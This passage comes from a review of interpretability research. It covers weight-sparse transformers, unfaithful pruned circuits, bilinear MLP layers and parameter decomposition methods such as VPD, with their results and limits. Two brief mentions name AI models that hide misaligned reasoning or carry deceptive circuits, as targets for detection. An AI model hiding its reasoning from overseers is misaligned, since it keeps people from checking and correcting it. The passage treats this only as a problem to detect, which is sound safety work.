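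Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also found that neurons do fairly specific things that people can describe briefly and predict. Their co-author Nick Cammarata helped write the 2020 article that explained mixed neurons by superposition. In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now argues that this explanation was wrong for the image classifier InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to its architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He presents the broader argument as a working hypothesis.

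If neurons are readable after all, researchers may not need to train transcoders to find units with clear meanings. Doing without transcoders would remove one source of error, but not interference weights. In the one-layer model, thousands of tokens and logits have to share 256 entries of the residual stream, whichever units researchers use for the MLP layer, and the weight from "IN" to "utions" doesn't pass through a neuron.

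Anthropic's team may not be the one to find a better basis. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's focus had moved away from fully decomposing models into interpretable parts. The team now prioritises research that could improve AI safety immediately or within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

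## 2024 to 2026: training or decomposing models so that weights can be read

Turner and colleagues started with an ordinary trained model and looked for weights to discard. Other researchers have tried to make the weights easier to read. Some train the model, or its replacement, to have few connections, some change the MLP layer, and some divide the weights into new units.

### Transformers with almost all weights at zero

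In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

Each neuron in such a model can read from or write to only a few entries of the residual stream, called channels. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many channels, so a person can read the weights between neurons and channels directly, without a transcoder. In a comment titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this approach a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights, but says it comes "at a terrible cost" in training.

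To find circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two completions. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it, with every other node fixed at its average activation. The nodes are individual neurons, channels inside attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. At the same task loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well.

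One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron has a positive activation on either kind of opening mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A later attention head takes its keys from the first neuron. Its query at the end of the string is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark.
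3. The head takes its values from the second neuron, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string, where it raises the logit of the matching one.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which matter here. A person could check all 41, so Gao and colleagues were optimistic that one could understand the circuit without any examples of the task. They were less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets. Its main channels have 283 other connections, and some smaller parts that the researchers left out of their account add 1,217 more.

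The researchers could still use the bracket circuit to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. The model decides whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise it. Both changes made the model choose the wrong ending, and long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. The researchers predicted the model's errors from the circuit before testing for them, which is strong evidence for the explanation.

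Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its readability, but the team struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train frontier models this way.

They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect. A sparse model might therefore help explain a dense one, but researchers would again have to show that both models work by the same steps.

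### Small circuits that mislead

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on short stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, and these circuits looked interpretable, but what they did often differed from what the full model did.

In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that would perform a nonsensical task: predicting "when" after "when rita went to the woods," and "is" after the same phrase about Leo. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "she" or "he". The model can't have learned the nonsensical task from stories, so the search must have built the circuit from parts the model used for other things.

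Another task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Drori selected circuits using only sentences about a male and a female character. A circuit could therefore succeed either by matching the first character's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right on 81% of sentences in which both characters had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. Of 100 searches, 77 found circuits that were accurate enough, but many of these failed almost completely on the same-gender sentences.

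Drori blames the unfaithful circuits on the search rather than the sparse training. Deleting enough nodes can leave a circuit that produces the right answer in a way the full model never does. In one circuit, for example, an attention head attended equally to every word, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name. Drori had set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, but later suspected that the averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes.

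This is a serious objection to using circuit size as a measure of readability, including in OpenAI's 16-fold comparison. It is weaker against the bracket circuit, because a prediction about long lists based on that circuit held in the full model. Gao and colleagues also found that deleting only the circuits' nodes severely impaired the full models on their tasks.

A more direct test is to check when each individual weight matters across the training data. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single MLP weights to zero and recorded which predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule, as a Python function, for when the weight matters. A rule passed if it applied to at most half of all text positions, restoring the weight only at those positions undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring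 it only at the other positions undid at most 25%.

On text not used to write the rules, 15.0% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed, as did 9.6% of those from a sparse model by Drori. The figures were 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% for Pythia-70M. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to describe across all inputs, independently of any search for circuits. But the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does, and most nonzero weights still have no short rule.

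### Removing connections between transcoder features

Drori had earlier tried to make the replacement model sparse without changing the original model. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025), each virtual weight between two features has a switch that is either on for every input or off for every input. Training sets these switches along with the features, and a penalty keeps most switches off. This should remove large weights between features that are never active together, while keeping the useful negative weights that ERA and TWERA miss. Olah and colleagues mention this kind of mask as a practical way to get weights without interference.

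Drori tested the method on the six-layer Pythia-70M. Many connections made sense. For example, a feature for capitalized words after "of" received its strongest input from features for "of". But that feature had 169 inputs, and most of them seemed to respond to "of" in different contexts, though a single feature would have been enough. Many other features were never active, and the reconstruction was poor even with every connection switched on. Drori drew no firm conclusion about the method and doubted that a reader could learn much more from the results than from the largest virtual weights of ordinary autoencoders.

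The replacement also takes its attention patterns from the original model and doesn't explain them. Its memory use is another obstacle to applying it to large models. With 4,096 features in each dictionary, every pair of dictionaries needs about 16.8 million switches, and doubling the number of features in each quadruples that.

### MLP layers without an elementwise nonlinearity

To avoid the nonlinear function in ordinary neurons, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers that multiply two linear functions of the input:

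g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

The symbol ⊙ means that the first entry of Wx multiplies the first entry of Vx, and so on. Choose a direction u in the layer's output, such as the one that raises the score of a particular answer. If w_k and v_k are the k-th rows of W and V, then

u · g(x) = Σ_k u_k (w_k · x)(v_k · x) = xᵀQx.

Q is a fixed symmetric matrix, and each of its entries describes how strongly a pair of inputs acts on u. Its eigenvectors qᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ divide the output into separate terms:

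xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (qᵢ · x)².

For example, suppose the output is the product of two feature activations, p and q. The formula rewrites this as ¼(p + q)² − ¼(p − q)². The first term grows when the features are active together, and the second subtracts from the output when their activations differ. The effect of p still depends on q, as it can with a ReLU neuron, but here a reader can see the dependence in the weights.

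In toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, Pearce and colleagues found that a few interpretable eigenvectors accounted for much of these matrices. They also reported that bilinear layers performed competitively with standard layers. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), found that the eigenvectors were easier to interpret after training with weight decay, which favours small weights, or with added noise.

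Of these approaches, bilinear layers give the most complete description of an MLP layer from weights alone, apparently with little loss in performance. But developers have to choose them before training, so they don't make an existing model with ordinary layers readable. Researchers must also know what the direction u means. They know this for a classifier's outputs, but in the middle of a language model they would need features from some other method. Those features would still share the residual stream, so bilinear layers don't remove interference between them.

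### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition leaves the model unchanged and looks for components larger than a single weight. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three conditions for these components. They must add up to the model's original parameters, the model must need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each must be as simple as possible. Under the second condition, for example, a component for closing brackets would be needed after an open bracket and removable elsewhere.

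The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). For each input, it estimates how much each component contributed to the output, keeps only the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the model's behaviour. The researchers tried it on three toy models. It needed a lot of computing resources because each component can be as large as the whole model. The researchers also listed its sensitivity to training settings as a problem to solve.

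The stochastic version divides each weight matrix separately into subcomponents of the form u vᵀ, each of which reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents are necessary at each position in a text, and training tests its predictions by removing random amounts of the others. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this version to transformers.

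Both versions produce units made entirely of weights, but researchers can't find these units from the weights alone. There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of such subcomponents, so the methods choose one by running the model on text. The subcomponents they find therefore depend on that text, much as the measures for filtering interference do.

### A whole language model in 10,000 parts

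In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun and colleagues applied a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to their small four-layer language model. They decomposed every weight matrix except the embedding and unembedding matrices. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but the model only ever used about 10,000 of them and needed an average of 205 at each position.

The word "adversarial" refers to a stricter test of which subcomponents are necessary. Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both seem unnecessary, but removing either one alone shifts it by 2. VPD therefore requires the model to work with any combination of the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents removed, and training searches for the most damaging combination. Someone who works on parameter decomposition recommended the same test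 for pruned circuits in a comment on Drori's 2026 post.

Braun and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents left on. They also compared each loss with the original model's progress during training:

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Point in the original training with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| The necessary ones and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
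| The necessary ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

The necessary subcomponents alone thus predict text about as well as the model did an eighth of the way through training, so an explanation that uses only them leaves out much of what the model learned later.

The decomposition did avoid splitting features into ever narrower ones, which is one reason attribution graphs are hard to compare. Larger transcoders kept doing this, but when the researchers allowed up to four times as many subcomponents, the number in use hardly changed. Different prompts are therefore more likely to involve the same subcomponents.

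Some connections between subcomponents also hold across inputs. The researchers calculated a fixed interaction strength for each pair of query and key subcomponents in an attention layer, at every distance between two tokens. They used only the weights and one statistic from the data, the usual sign of each subcomponent's activation. One query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts strongly with a key subcomponent for the word "it". This pair helps the model recognize phrases such as "it is", but on real prompts it also linked verbs to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

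To follow a computation through all four layers, however, Braun and colleagues returned to attribution graphs of single prompts. They traced how the model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown." The graph contained 150 subcomponents when they used adversarial testing, but without it, six were enough to raise the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895. The six gave a simple explanation: one path carries the information that a princess is female, and another predicts a pronoun after "lost". But when an adversary could choose which of the other subcomponents to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005.

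The neat explanation must therefore leave out most of the computation in the princess graph, and the researchers did not try to explain all 150 subcomponents. The graph for "The prince lost his crown." had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared in the first graph at the same positions. Braun and colleagues hope to combine such graphs to explain wider behaviour, since including a subcomponent that one prompt requires should do no harm on another prompt that doesn't need it. They aren't sure that their decomposition is robust enough for this. When they searched for damaging combinations of subcomponents, the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320.

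Changing a subcomponent also tests whether its label is accurate. The researchers rewrote the output direction of a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons, so that the model completed them as surprised faces. The edit worked with limited side effects, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did better, and the researchers had picked a favourable case. A hackathon project, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, trained only selected subcomponents of the same model and got better results after narrowing the selection to a single subcomponent labelled as specific to German.

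### Larger models

In a May 2026 post about VPD, Braun and colleagues wrote that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A commenter doubted that it suits the circuits that matter most for safety, since a circuit behind deceptive behaviour might be active on a large share of tokens. One of the researchers replied that VPD had isolated the mechanism for attending to the previous token, which is used almost everywhere, but conceded that the method would have difficulty separating several circuits in one layer if all of them were always active.

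A later comparison suggests that VPD needs changes before it will work on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B. They then asked a language model to find the odd one out among five text samples, four of which activated the same component. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 20% of the time with VPD's components, no better than guessing, and 62% of the time with components from their own method.

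Cao and colleagues' method relies more heavily on activations. It learns a set of sparse features for the residual stream and gives each feature its own weight component, which is on only when the feature is active. The components learn to reproduce the matrix's output, so training doesn't have to backpropagate through all the later layers. But Cao and colleagues left out the tests that remove components in many combinations, because these had mixed or negative effects. Their components are easier to interpret at this scale, but less protected against the kind of error Drori found. They also decomposed only one matrix, not a whole model.

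### Interference between components

Parameter components are made of the model's own weights, but they still interact through the residual stream, so they have virtual weights between them, as features do. Turner and colleagues note in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that these virtual weights "will exhibit similar genres of interference". In the VPD model, about 10,000 subcomponents share a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so many of them must overlap.

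Braun and colleagues had acknowledged part of this in May, three months before that note. They expected superposition to cause more interactions between activations and subcomponents than matter for the output. This is one reason they measure a subcomponent's activation and its importance separately. They also don't want complete robustness to adversarial removal, because an adversary could exploit random interference from unused parts of the network and make a good decomposition fail. The importance scores help identify which subcomponents matter on a given input, but they don't give a fixed list of the connections that matter.

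Olah and colleagues raised a different objection in July 2025. Parameter decomposition assumes that a model's weights are a sum of parts, but in their doubling example a single weight of 2 served two features. One could treat that weight as a single component, but they think this is less natural when two circuits only partly share a weight and its ideal value differs between them.

Cao and colleagues use essentially the ERA score, applied to weight components instead of features, to choose which connections between components to read. They used it to recover much of a known GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences about two people, including the parts that detect a repeated name. Like ERA, the score depends on the choice of text and misses connections that always keep their target from being used.
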